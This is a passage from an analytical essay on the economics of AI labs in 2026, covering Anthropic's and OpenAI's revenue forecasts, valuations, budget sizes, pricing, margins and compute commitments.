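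Investors do not seem to be counting on the $10 trillion path either. Under the middle assumptions, labs with $10 trillion in revenue in 2030 would be worth $50 trillion then and about $34 trillion today. Anthropic and OpenAI are valued at about $3 trillion together, which implies at most about a 9% chance of that path, even if they would be worthless in every other outcome. With a 10% margin and a multiple of 20, the limit rises to 22%. Investors may also think $10 trillion in revenue is likelier than this but expect competition, taxes or governments to take most of the profit. In that case, share prices are weak evidence about revenue.

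The price of a newly listed company is a noisy forecast. In early October, prospective buyers thought Anthropic was worth up to $2 trillion. By early November, after a company briefing and a fall in technology shares, they were discussing $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion. On the first day of trading, the shares reached $115 before closing 16% lower. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) quotes an analyst who thought some buyers did not want to miss a rare chance to own part of a leading AI company. It also gives an estimate that index funds will buy up to 30% of the offered shares by the end of the year. These funds buy whatever their index contains, without judging Anthropic's prospects.

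*AI 2027* predicted too little revenue but too high a valuation relative to revenue. In the scenario, the leading lab is worth $2.5 trillion in 2026 with a run rate of $55 billion, or about $45 for each dollar of annual sales. Investors paid about $22 per dollar of annual sales for Anthropic, even on the fully diluted value. They are less willing to bet on future growth than investors in the scenario, even though they have seen revenue grow faster.

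### One surge behind many of the misses

*AI 2027*, the superforecasters and Anthropic's planners all forecast too little revenue for 2026, but their errors are not independent. All three underestimated the jump in Anthropic's sales after its coding agents improved in late 2025. OpenAI stayed fairly close to its plan for the year. If Anthropic's run rate had only tripled in 2026, to $27 billion, the labs' combined run rate would have been about $77 billion in late November, and the superforecasters would probably have looked slightly too optimistic.

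A fairer count is one large surprise in 2026 and a smaller one in 2025, when survey respondents were far too low but *AI 2027* and both labs came close. Two surprises in the same direction are a reason to give more weight to high forecasts for 2027. But they are weak evidence that forecasters will always be too low, especially since the most recent forecast in the table, OpenAI's $70 billion, is about to prove too high.

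Forecasters who were too low may also still be right that AI sales will level off. Sales have already passed $50 billion a year, but they could still level off at $400 billion, for example. Based on the record of earlier companies, Epoch AI judged in autumn 2025 that OpenAI would probably not reach $100 billion in revenue in 2028. OpenAI could still do so, but it would need to grow by about 55% a year from its current run rate. Anthropic will reach $100 billion first if its 2027 revenue matches analysts' expectations.

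Ceilings have been hard to estimate too. In the same article, Epoch AI made a rough guess at how much revenue current and near-term AI products could bring in. It assumed that they would make work that people can do remotely, about a fifth of world output, 10% more productive, and that the seller would keep a tenth of the gain:

$110 trillion × 20% × 10% × 10% = $220 billion a year

Less than a year later, the generative AI industry's sales were approaching $200 billion. Sales might therefore be close to the limit for this kind of product, which would fit the slowdown of late 2026. Alternatively, the tools may have become more useful than Epoch AI assumed, or customers may be paying for benefits they have not yet received. Epoch AI thought the eventual market for AI would be much larger, and none of the forecasts in the table includes a level at which sales will stop growing.

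## Whether the money comes from software budgets or wages

How large AI sales eventually become depends partly on where the money comes from. If the labs mainly take a share of what firms already spend on software and advertising, they could become about as large as today's biggest technology companies. Sales of many trillions of dollars a year would have to come largely from money that employers now pay in wages, or from work that firms would never have paid people to do.

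### The size of each budget

The research firm Gartner expects the world to spend $1.46 trillion on software in 2026 and $6.39 trillion on all information technology, according to IT-Online's *IT spend will breach $7trn for the first time in 2027* (2026). The marketing research company WARC forecasts that advertising spending will come to $1.34 trillion, according to invidis' *Market Research* (2026).

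Wages are harder to add up. JetBrains' *Developer Ecosystem Data Playground* counts 19.6 million professional software developers worldwide in 2024, while SlashData uses a broader definition and counts 48.4 million. In *The Trillion Dollar AI Software Development Stack*, the venture capital firm a16z assumes that each developer produces $100,000 of value a year, which it considers slightly high worldwide. At that rate, the 19.6 million professionals would produce about $2 trillion a year, which is a rough and probably generous estimate of their total pay.

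Hindustan Times' *See How Anthropic Arrived at Its Mind-Boggling $40 Trillion Market Opportunity* explains that the $40 trillion in Anthropic's prospectus is the value of the work that knowledge workers do. Their pay is probably much lower. Workers of all kinds receive roughly half of world output, or about $60 trillion, so knowledge workers would have to receive two thirds of all pay to earn $40 trillion.

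The table shows what the labs would earn from 5%, 20% and 50% of each budget. The last column gives the labs' combined run rate of $131 billion as a share of each total budget.

| Budget | Size | 5% | 20% | 50% | Labs' revenue as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising (2026) | $1.34 trillion | $67 billion | $268 billion | $670 billion | 10% |
| Software (2026) | $1.46 trillion | $73 billion | $293 billion | $732 billion | 9% |
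| Developers' pay (2024 headcount) | About $2 trillion | $100 billion | $400 billion | $1 trillion | 7% |
| All information technology (2026) | $6.39 trillion | $320 billion | $1.3 trillion | $3.2 trillion | 2% |
| Value of knowledge work (2025) | $40 trillion | $2 trillion | $8 trillion | $20 trillion | 0.3% |
| All labor income (2025) | About $60 trillion | $3 trillion | $12 trillion | $30 trillion | 0.2% |

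The rows overlap, since software is part of information technology and developers are knowledge workers. The technology total also includes $879 billion for data center systems, many of which run the labs' own models. The labs can't capture that spending as revenue, because it is a cost of serving their customers. Software and technology services together come to about $3 trillion, and a fifth of that would be $600 billion.

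The first two rows fit the view that AI will become a large but ordinary industry. A fifth of software and advertising spending is $561 billion, and half is only $1.4 trillion. Once their revenue reached somewhere around $1 trillion, the labs would need to start drawing heavily on wages or create a lot of new spending. That threshold rises over time, because software spending will reach about $2.6 trillion in 2030 if it keeps growing by 15% a year.

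Software budgets alone could supply the revenue that some investors expect. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) estimates that Anthropic would need $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030 to justify its May valuation of $965 billion. That would be 13% to 18% of software spending that year, or about 1% of the value of knowledge work.

A large potential market gives a company room to grow, but it is weak evidence of large future sales. When Airbnb went public in 2020, it estimated its market at $3.4 trillion, counting everything people spend on stays and experiences. Its revenue in 2024 was about $11 billion, or 0.3% of that. Earlier in 2026, SpaceX claimed a market of $28.5 trillion, mostly from AI.

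### Who pays the labs today

OpenAI earned about 60% of its revenue from consumers and 40% from businesses in March 2026, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Touts Early Advertising Win After Buzzkill Cutbacks*. It had more than 50 million subscribers and total sales of $2 billion a month (Infobae, *OpenAI ya vende más a empresas que a usuarios*, 2026), so the average subscriber paid about $24 a month. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later said at a conference that business sales had doubled in the third quarter and overtaken consumer sales (Perez, *OpenAI president Greg Brockman says company could be IPO ready in 2027*).

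Anthropic instead splits its revenue into usage fees and subscriptions. The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026) puts usage fees at 83% of revenue in the first half of 2026, the same share as in 2025. The next table applies these proportions to the latest run rates. It assumes that Anthropic's mix has not changed since June and that businesses provide half of OpenAI's revenue, the lowest figure consistent with Brockman's statement.

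| Type of revenue | Annual rate | Share of the labs' total |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, usage fees | $67 billion | 51% |
| OpenAI, sales to businesses | At least $25 billion | At least 19% |
| OpenAI, consumer subscriptions | Up to $23 billion | Up to 18% |
| Anthropic, subscriptions | $14 billion | 11% |
| OpenAI, advertising | $2 billion | 2% |

Businesses therefore account for about 70% or more of the labs' sales, since most usage fees come from companies. Revenue from coding tools is spread across these rows, and neither lab publishes a current total for it. In Lauricella's *How Anthropic makes money*, PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes says Claude Code had passed a run rate of $2.5 billion in February 2026. That was about 18% of Anthropic's revenue at the time, but the figure excludes revenue from programmers who use Claude through other companies' tools.

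Anthropic's sales come mainly from large accounts. Customers that pay it at least $100,000 a year provided $12 billion in the first half of 2026, or 74% of revenue, and their number grew from about 950 to about 11,900 in a year, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO*. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that more than 1,900 of them paid at least $1 million and about 250 paid at least $10 million. More than half of the Fortune 500 already pay at least $100,000, so Anthropic's future growth within the Fortune 500 will have to come mostly from higher spending per company.

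Anthropic still depends heavily on a few customers. Two provided nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan*. In the first nine months of 2026, five customers provided a quarter of revenue, paying an average of about $1.7 billion each. Their share was 21% in the third quarter, which implies about 29% in the first half if they were the same five companies. Revenue is becoming less concentrated, but many customers have no long-term contract and could cut their spending at any time, as Muppidi and Hirsch (2026) note in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*.

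John-David Lovelock, an analyst at Gartner (2026), said in May that technology companies had driven most AI spending so far. Meta and Microsoft, for example, paid Anthropic billions of dollars before they began steering staff toward in-house tools, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*. Much of the labs' revenue may therefore come from the engineering budgets of one unusually rich industry.

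Some of OpenAI's new business revenue also came from money that companies had been spending on Anthropic's tools, rather than from software budgets or wages. Among about 120,000 companies that use the two labs' tools, Anthropic's share of spending fell from three quarters at the start of 2026 to about half in September, according to Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*.

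### OpenAI's advertising

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. Mint's *OpenAI’s ad business hits $1 billion within 200 days* explains that they are shown to people on the free version and on Go, a subscription plan. Ad revenue reached an annual rate of $100 million within two months, $1 billion by the end of August and $2 billion in November. Soon afterward, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, mentioned a figure of $3 billion, which was sales on Cyber Monday alone scaled up to a year. Gupta reports in *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch* that Friar said it would take a while for this to become a steady rate.

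In April, OpenAI told investors to expect $2.5 billion from advertising in 2026 and $100 billion by the end of the decade, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Ad Business Reaches $1 Billion Run Rate* (2026). The growth since then implies revenue of about $1 billion at most for 2026. WPP Media (2026) expects advertising in all AI search products to reach $100 billion in 2030, so OpenAI would have to take that entire market to meet its long-term target.

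The wider market is large, with advertisers set to spend about $296 billion on search in 2026. Shares in Meta, Alphabet and Reddit fell when OpenAI announced its first $1 billion in annualized ad revenue, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Ads Business Alone Hits $1B Annualized Revenue*. But WARC expects Alphabet, Amazon and Meta's combined share of advertising outside China to rise slightly, to 61.5% by 2028. If OpenAI does reach $100 billion, its ad business will be about a third the size of today's search advertising, which still fits the ordinary-industry view.

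### Coding as the test case

Programming is the first skilled job for which firms have bought AI on a large scale, so it offers the best early evidence on whether they buy AI as a tool or as a worker. If they buy it as a worker, they compare its price with a salary rather than with the prices of other tools.

American software developers and testers earned a median of $134,040 in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*. The investment bank William Blair expects the average developer to eventually pay about $2,000 a year for AI tools (*Cracking the Code*). The a16z article estimates that even a simple coding assistant makes developers about 20% more productive. If each developer produces $100,000 of value a year, as a16z assumes, that gain is worth $20,000, and the $2,000 paid for AI tools would give their sellers a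 tenth of it.

At the other extreme, Anthropic calculated what its own staff's use of Claude would cost at the prices it charges customers. Since April 2026, that amount has exceeded its monthly spending on employees, excluding pay in shares, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*.

| Case | AI spending per developer | Share of median US pay |
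|---|---|---|
| William Blair's long-run average | $2,000 a year | 1.5% |
| The labs' entire revenue, divided among 19.6 million professionals | $6,700 a year | 5% |
| Anthropic's own use of Claude | More than its cash spending per employee | Over 100% of Anthropic's own pay |

The middle row is an upper limit, because much of the labs' revenue doesn't come from programming. For the average developer, AI coding therefore still costs about as much as an expensive software tool. Anthropic shows that a company can use far more, but it is a poor guide to what others would buy. It pays only the computing cost of its own models, and it uses Claude to run experiments and produce training data, which few other companies need. It also had good reason to publicize the comparison just before selling shares.

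Even Anthropic, a heavy user of AI, increased its staff more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026. Its quarterly revenue grew 86-fold over about the same period, so it needed far fewer employees per dollar of sales, but it was growing fast enough to keep hiring.

Software has long followed this pattern. TPRI (2026), a research group at Boston University, found that better tools and methods raised output per developer by 150% between 2003 and 2025. Total output rose even faster, so the number of developers grew. William Blair expects the same from AI and compares it to spreadsheets, which did not reduce the number of finance jobs (*How AI Is Revolutionizing Software Development*). The precedent is helpful, but the change was gradual and developers still had to write the code themselves. AI could raise output per developer much faster than demand for software can grow.

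### Runaway bills and spending caps

Companies' reactions to their AI bills offer another clue. In the interview with Rolfes, Lauricella said companies complained that they had gone "from like zero to $10 million" because the bill depended on what individual developers chose to do. Rolfes gave the example of Uber, which reportedly found its bill far too high. Since a brief craze in early 2026 for "tokenmaxxing", or using as many tokens as possible, companies of all kinds have begun to watch their AI spending more closely and set limits for their engineers. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* adds that some organizations have already pulled back because of the cost.

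These accounts suggest that most firms added AI to their existing costs instead of paying for it by cutting staff. A company that replaced a $10 million team with a $10 million AI bill would have seen no jump in total spending. Caps also suggest that managers doubted whether the last few million dollars of tokens were worth the price, since a cap would make little sense if each extra dollar clearly saved two dollars of wages.

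But a firm may also cap AI spending because it measures the benefits poorly. Managers see the AI bill every month, while the benefits of faster programming are spread over many projects and hard to count. Caps also haven't stopped total spending from rising. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter of 2026. The firms most likely to cut spending on wages to buy AI may also do so slowly, by not replacing people who leave, which would be hard to spot in accounts of surprising bills.

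### Whether AI replaces or feeds software companies

If AI revenue came mainly out of existing software budgets, other software sales should be shrinking, but Gartner's figures show no such fall. Software spending grew 13.9% in 2025, to $1.27 trillion, according to IT-Online's *Global IT spend on track to hit $6,37trn* (2026), and Gartner expects it to grow 15.2% in 2026 and 14.6% in 2027.

Some of that growth is AI itself. The labs booked $17.7 billion in 2025 and will probably book around $90 billion in 2026. If Gartner counts all of this as software, other software spending still grows by almost 10%, from about $1,253 billion to $1,374 billion. Spending on technology services, which are largely people's work, is growing by 4.4%, slightly faster than the year before.

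Higher prices explain part of the increase. Lovelock said in October 2025 that AI features had become ubiquitous in software that companies already owned, and that these features cost more money (Petri's *Global IT Investments to Hit Record $6.08 Trillion by 2026*). A software company that adds an AI assistant may pay a lab for the tokens, in which case the lab's revenue comes through the software budget, whatever the assistant replaces. Lovelock warned in July 2026 that the overall growth was not benefiting all vendors, and that paying for AI was one of several strains on technology budgets.

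Investors worried about replacement sold software shares heavily in early February 2026, after Anthropic released Claude add-ons for legal work and other office tasks. The sell-off is compatible with rising sales in 2026, because it reflects worries about later years. The main worry is about software priced per user, as this invented example illustrates.

| Customer's situation | Users | Monthly price per user | Software company's monthly revenue |
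|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | $100 | $100,000 |
| AI features added, staff cut by a tenth | 900 | $120 | $108,000 |
| AI features added, staff cut by half | 500 | $120 | $60,000 |

AI helps the software company grow in the second row and makes it shrink in the third. The company could charge for each completed task instead, but it would then compete more directly with the labs. Customers could also use coding agents to write their own replacements for simple programs.

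William Blair argues that AI will increase demand for some established products. More AI-written code means more security flaws to fix and more compliance checks, and companies still need a reliable record of their data and of who may use it. Software that mainly provides a convenient interface looks more vulnerable. The spending data so far fit the view that AI increases spending on software overall, but they come from a period when most customers still had nearly all their staff.

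### Why $100 of wages is not $100 of revenue

Even when AI replaces paid work, the lab receives only part of the money. Suppose an insurance company pays its staff $100 (an invented figure) to process a claim. It then buys an AI tool from a software company, which buys tokens from a lab.

| Where the $100 goes after the change | Amount |
|---|---|
| Staff, for the parts AI cannot do | $30 |
| Staff, for checking the AI's work | $15 |
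| Software company, after paying the lab | $6 |
| Lab | $9 |
| Insurer's saving | $40 |

Wages fall by $55, but the lab earns only $9. The insurer wouldn't have reorganized without a saving, and the lab can't charge much more if a rival offers a similar model. If other insurers adopt the same tool, competition could force the insurer to pass most of its $40 saving on to policyholders as lower premiums.

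If AI did the same to all knowledge work, the labs would earn 9% of the value of that work. That would be $3.6 trillion a year on Anthropic's figure of $40 trillion, or $1.8 trillion if knowledge workers are actually paid $20 trillion. So AI could eliminate more than half of office wages worldwide, and the labs' sales would still be far below $10 trillion.

To earn $10 trillion from $40 trillion of work, AI labs could charge $25 per claim instead of $9, but that would leave the insurer a saving of only $24. The labs could also sell more. AI has cut the cost of processing a claim from $100 to $60, and for many kinds of work, though probably not insurance claims, customers would order more at a lower price. If they ordered 2.8 times as much, the labs would earn $25 for every $100 of the original wages. Staff would earn $45 per task on 2.8 times as many tasks, or about $125 for every $100 they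 earned before. Their total pay would rise by a quarter even though each task needed less than half as much human work.

Software output has grown by about this much since 2003, and developer employment has risen with it. But for the labs to reach $10 trillion this way in the early 2030s, demand for most kinds of office work would have to grow as much in a few years as demand for software did in two decades.

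## How much revenue competition and computing costs leave to the labs

In the insurance example, the insurer saved $40 per claim and the lab earned $9. Competition could shrink the lab's share further. If several companies sell equally good models, customers can switch to the cheapest, which could push the price down to barely above the cost of computing power. AI could then change much of the economy while the companies that make it earn little.

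### What innovators usually keep

The economist William Nordhaus estimated how much of the benefit of new technology goes to the companies that introduce it, using data on American nonfarm businesses from 1948 to 2001. He compared how much productivity gains lowered prices with how much they raised profits above the normal return on investment and risk. NBER's summary of the study, *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), reports that innovators captured about 7% of the benefit in the first year. That advantage shrank by about 20% a year as patents expired and rivals copied or improved on the invention.

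Over the life of an innovation, its makers kept about 2.2% of the total benefit. The figure is lower than 7% because the extra profit fades while the benefit to everyone else continues. Counting each future year's gains as worth about 9% less than the previous year's roughly reproduces the result:

share kept = 7% × 9% ÷ (9% + 20%) ≈ 2.2%

At that rate, an innovation worth $10 trillion would bring its makers about $220 billion in extra profit. But 2.2% is an average for the whole economy. Drug companies with strong patents keep much more, and weather forecasters, whose methods are public, keep almost nothing. With the same discounting and 20% erosion, a company that captured half the benefit in the first year would keep about 16%. The estimate also applies to profit rather than sales, so a lab could sell trillions of dollars' worth of AI and pass nearly all the money on to its suppliers.

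Chatbot users seem to keep a lot of the value AI creates for them. *What is Generative AI Worth?* asked American adults how much someone would have to pay them to give up AI chatbots for a month. In March 2026, the average was $124.50. Across 115 million users, that comes to $172 billion a year, well above the study's estimate of US revenue from generative AI. However, the median answer was only $11.40. If every user valued chatbots at the median, the total would be about $16 billion, so a minority of users accounts for most of the benefit. The survey also leaves out the gains to firms, which are the labs' main customers.

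### Falling prices

The price of AI text processing fell 97%, from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in autumn 2026, according to Morningstar data in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. OpenAI and Anthropic both cut prices in 2026, OpenAI by much more. The table gives their prices per million tokens, first for input and then for output. The earlier prices come from Woolf's *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (2026), and the later ones from *Yapay zekâda fiyat yarışı kızıştı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Dünya.

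| Model line | June or July 2026 | 22 September 2026 | Fall in price of written text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Sol (large) | $5 / $30 | $2 / $10 | 67% |
| OpenAI Luna (small) | $1 / $6 | $0.10 / $0.50 | 92% |
| Anthropic Opus (large) | $5 / $25 | $4 / $20 | 20% |

The newer models were also better, so customers gained more than the table shows. Opus 5.5 uses fewer tokens and less computing power than Opus 5 for the same job, and Anthropic calculates that a typical task costs 40% less.

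Some of this is ordinary technical progress. OpenAI said that greater efficiency had partly paid for its July price cuts, according to CNA's *OpenAI cuts prices on smaller models as businesses scrutinize AI spend*, and Anthropic said it had cut prices without hurting its margins. Competition explains why the labs passed the savings on. Chinese companies offer open models, which anyone can download and run, and Epoch AI estimates that these trail the best closed models by only about four months. The Chinese company Moonshot charges half as much for its Kimi K3.1 Pro as Anthropic does for Opus 5.5. Matt Rogers, who runs the food-waste company Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential" in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026).

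Many developers have already switched to open models for some of their work. On Vercel, a platform for building software, open models handled 13% of text traffic in April 2026 and more than half in August. Yet Anthropic received nearly two thirds of the money spent there. Developers seem to use cheap models for easy work and pay a high price for the best model on hard tasks.

A lab can therefore charge a premium only briefly, and it has to keep releasing better models to keep its prices up. Most of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models less than six months old, and a customer willing to wait four months can get similar quality from an open model.

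### How price, usage and revenue interact

Lower prices reduce revenue only if usage doesn't grow enough to make up for them. After a 50% price cut, usage has to double to keep revenue the same, and after a 97% cut, it has to reach about 33 times its earlier level. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, thinks even a 90% price cut would not reduce total spending on AI if usage kept growing at its current pace.

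Profit also depends on the cost of serving customers. In the example below, a lab sells 100 million tasks at $1 each and spends 15 cents on computing for each. It then halves its price to 50 cents.

| Case | Price | Tasks | Revenue | Serving cost | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | $1.00 | 100 million | $100 million | $15 million | $85 million |
| Usage doubles | $0.50 | 200 million | $100 million | $30 million | $70 million |
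| Usage doubles, and each task needs half as much computing | $0.50 | 200 million | $100 million | $15 million | $85 million |
| Usage quadruples | $0.50 | 400 million | $200 million | $60 million | $140 million |

The last row has the best outcome, but it requires four times as much compute to serve customers. A lab that can't get that much has to turn customers away or keep its price higher.

Usage can respond quickly to price cuts. OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% on 30 July. By the week ending 18 August, Luna was the third most used model on OpenRouter, a service that sends requests to many companies' models, while Opus 5 was ninth, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. But the ranking counts tokens, and at Luna's prices many tokens bring in little money.

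### What the labs have left after costs

A traditional software company spends very little to serve each additional customer, so it typically has a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the product) of 60% to 80%. AI models use computing power every time they answer, and many people once expected this to keep the labs' margins low.

Anthropic now does better than most software companies on this measure. In the first half of 2026 it took in $16.3 billion in revenue and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, which left 85 cents of each dollar, up from 12 cents a year earlier (Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Marketing and the fees it pays to cloud companies reduce this to 66 cents. Scarcity probably explains part of the improvement. Anthropic says customers want more computing than it can supply, which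 helps it charge high prices.

OpenAI's margin is harder to pin down because most ChatGPT users pay nothing. Its revenue in 2025 was $13.07 billion, and its gross margin could be anywhere from 33% to 66%:

| Costs included | Amount | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for paying users | About $4.5 billion | 66% |
| "Cost of revenue" in the company's accounts | $7.5 billion | 43% |
| Computing for all users | About $8.8 billion | 33% |

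*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) gives the first and last amounts, and TechSpot gives the middle one. OpenAI uses the first approach for its internal "compute margin" (Fortune, 2025). Leaving out the cost of free users is reasonable if they are a form of advertising, but OpenAI still has to pay to serve them. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had hoped for 46% in 2025 on the strictest measure but missed because it had to buy expensive capacity at short notice. The margin recovered to 39% in the first quarter of 2026.

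The two labs' overall results in 2026 differ widely. The next table gives amounts in billions of dollars. Its operating results exclude share-based pay, and Anthropic's also exclude charges for matching its employees' donations. The figures come from Sacra, The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*, Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*, and The Decoder's *OpenAI burned through $1.22 per dollar earned*. Anthropic's first-quarter ratio and OpenAI's first-quarter loss are calculated from other figures.

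| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute | Anthropic's operating result | OpenAI's revenue | OpenAI's operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.7 | $1.40 | – | 5.7 | −7.0 |
| Second | 11.6 | $2.08 | +2.2 | 6.7 | −10.1 |
| Third | 17.0 | $1.72 | +2.5 | 10.0 | −10.9 |

Excluding some costs, Anthropic's third-quarter profit was 15% of revenue, more than the 11% in early press reports. With all costs included, it made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third. It blamed the change mainly on $5 billion of computing capacity bought on expensive short-term contracts. OpenAI lost $1.09 for every dollar of sales in the third quarter, and counting another $2.6 billion in share-based pay would bring the loss to about $13.5 billion (*WSJ*, via Kommersant). In August, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis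 had thought OpenAI might become profitable that quarter.

In Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research Partners, predicted that even Anthropic would have only one or two profitable quarters before losing money again. Anthropic warns that new capacity will add to its costs before bringing in revenue.

### Why training makes the margin hard to define

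Gross margin leaves out the cost of developing the models. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, at least $5.9 billion of it on training, research and internal use. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei argue that each model earns back its development cost, and that their companies lose money only because they are already paying for the next, larger model.

Sevilla and colleagues tested the argument on GPT-5, which was OpenAI's main model from August to December 2025. Because OpenAI doesn't publish revenue by model, they counted all of the company's revenue from those four months.

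1. Revenue was about $6 billion.
2. Computing for users cost about $4 billion, which left a gross profit of $2 billion.
3. Staff, marketing and administration used up most of the rest.
4. OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the launch.

GPT-5 therefore failed to earn back its development cost before OpenAI replaced it, and at the same pace would have needed about ten months to do so. But with Anthropic's 2026 margin of 85%, the same sales would have left $5.1 billion and roughly covered the cost in four months. Altman and Amodei's argument was probably wrong about GPT-5 but could be right about some newer models.

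The answer also depends on which research costs are included. OpenAI may have built GPT-5 on discoveries from earlier models, and failed experiments can teach researchers something useful for later work. If Anthropic stopped training new models, it would be extremely profitable for a few months, but then its customers would move to better models elsewhere. For a lab that wants to keep its sales, training is therefore closer to a running cost than to a long-term investment like a factory.

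### Compute as a ceiling

Labs can sell only as much AI as their computers can produce:

revenue = compute used for customers × revenue per unit of compute

Industry analysts measure compute by the electrical power it needs. According to Dylan Patel, a megawatt of capacity costs $10 million to $15 million a year, and Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million a year per megawatt, apparently counting only capacity that serves customers. He expected both labs to have more than 5 gigawatts (5,000 megawatts) by the end of 2026. If 40% of that serves customers, as he estimates, Anthropic could earn about $100 billion a year at $50 million per megawatt. Its accounts suggest that serving customers takes a smaller share, at most 27% of computing costs, which would allow about $68 billion a year. October's run rate of $81 billion is between these two figures.

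The labs' compute has recently been growing about threefold a year. If the share of compute that serves customers stays the same, revenue can grow faster than that only if revenue per megawatt rises. The table starts from $50 million and assumes that compute triples every year.

| Yearly revenue growth | Revenue needed per megawatt after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | $50 million | $50 million |
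| Fivefold | $83 million | $139 million |
| Tenfold | $167 million | $556 million |

Anthropic's 2026 results resembled the last row of the table. Its revenue run rate grew ninefold while its compute roughly tripled, so revenue per megawatt must have roughly tripled. But its revenue per dollar of compute, which rose fivefold from early 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, fell in the third quarter.

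Revenue per megawatt can rise even when tokens get cheaper, because better chips and software produce more tokens from the same power. 22V Research (2026) gives an example in which Anthropic has 2 gigawatts, sells half of its output at $1.75 per million tokens and earns $45 billion a year. With 7 gigawatts and a price of $1, it earns more than $200 billion. That requires each gigawatt to produce at least 2.2 times as many tokens as before. This seems achievable, since Dylan Patel says the newest chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation.

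He expects the labs to earn $70 million to $80 million per megawatt by the end of 2027. Together with a tripling of compute, that would let revenue grow about 4.5-fold. But he expects the labs to give customers a smaller share of their compute, because they value AI research more than immediate sales. If that share fell from 40% to 30%, revenue would grow about 3.4-fold.

Computing capacity would limit the labs much more if they were to reach revenue of $10 trillion. If each megawatt serving customers earned $50 million, they would need 200 gigawatts for customers and 500 gigawatts in total. Dylan Patel expects the world to have a little over 200 gigawatts of AI compute by the end of 2028, and calls 100 gigawatts for the two labs a very aggressive goal. With 100 gigawatts divided in the same proportion, they would have to earn $250 million from each megawatt that serves customers, five times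 Anthropic's best figure so far.

Scarce compute also lets suppliers charge more. SpaceX, which had built data centers without first signing customers, sold capacity for $25 million to $40 million per megawatt, two to three times the usual price. In Observer's *Dario Amodei's $518 Billion Bet Gives AI's Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026), Veni Dhir, an investor at ADP Ventures, calls infrastructure companies "the biggest guaranteed winners". Dylan Patel thinks most capacity will still sell for less than $20 million per megawatt at the end of 2027, because builders usually need a signed customer before they can borrow. If the labs bid against each other for the remaining capacity, chip makers and data center owners could get much of the revenue from better models.

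### What the labs have promised to pay

To raise the ceiling, the labs have to reserve compute long before they know how much they will sell. Anthropic has $901 billion in commitments, of which $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months to September 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The table lists the largest contracts with named suppliers. Most of the figures come from Tom's Hardware, and the Google figure is a later one from Sacra.

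| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161 billion | Five-year leases | Only after a default |
| Google | At least $121 billion | 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Yes, from early 2027, with 90 days' notice |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
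| Microsoft | At least $45 billion | 2033 | Only after a serious breach or for undelivered capacity |
| Nscale | Up to $45 billion | 2033 | Only in limited cases, such as late delivery |
| Lambda | About $41 billion | 2034 | Partly, if Lambda can't lease the building in time |

Anthropic's four contracts with Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft total about $437 billion and are almost impossible to exit. If it uses less capacity than it promised to buy from Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. The main exception is its contract with SpaceX, which costs about $37 billion a year at full delivery, but which Anthropic could stop paying fairly quickly if sales disappointed.

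Anthropic has committed to spend an average of about $117 billion a year on computing from October 2027 to the end of 2030. At the third quarter's ratio of $1.72 in revenue per dollar of compute, that would bring in about $200 billion a year, close to the company's reported revenue target for 2028. The commitments therefore fit the growth Anthropic plans, which is far short of trillions. If revenue stayed at $81 billion, these payments would exceed sales by $36 billion a year before any salaries. Anthropic's $132 billion in cash and short-term investments would cover that gap for less than four years.

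OpenAI has taken a bigger risk relative to its size. It has promised to spend about $750 billion on computing by the end of the decade, according to Hindustan Times. That averages more than $180 billion a year over the four years to the end of 2030, which is over three and a half times its current run rate. OpenAI had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, enough to cover about three years of losses at the third quarter's rate. It has not published a prospectus, so outsiders can't check how many of its contracts it could cancel.

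### Suppliers that are also investors

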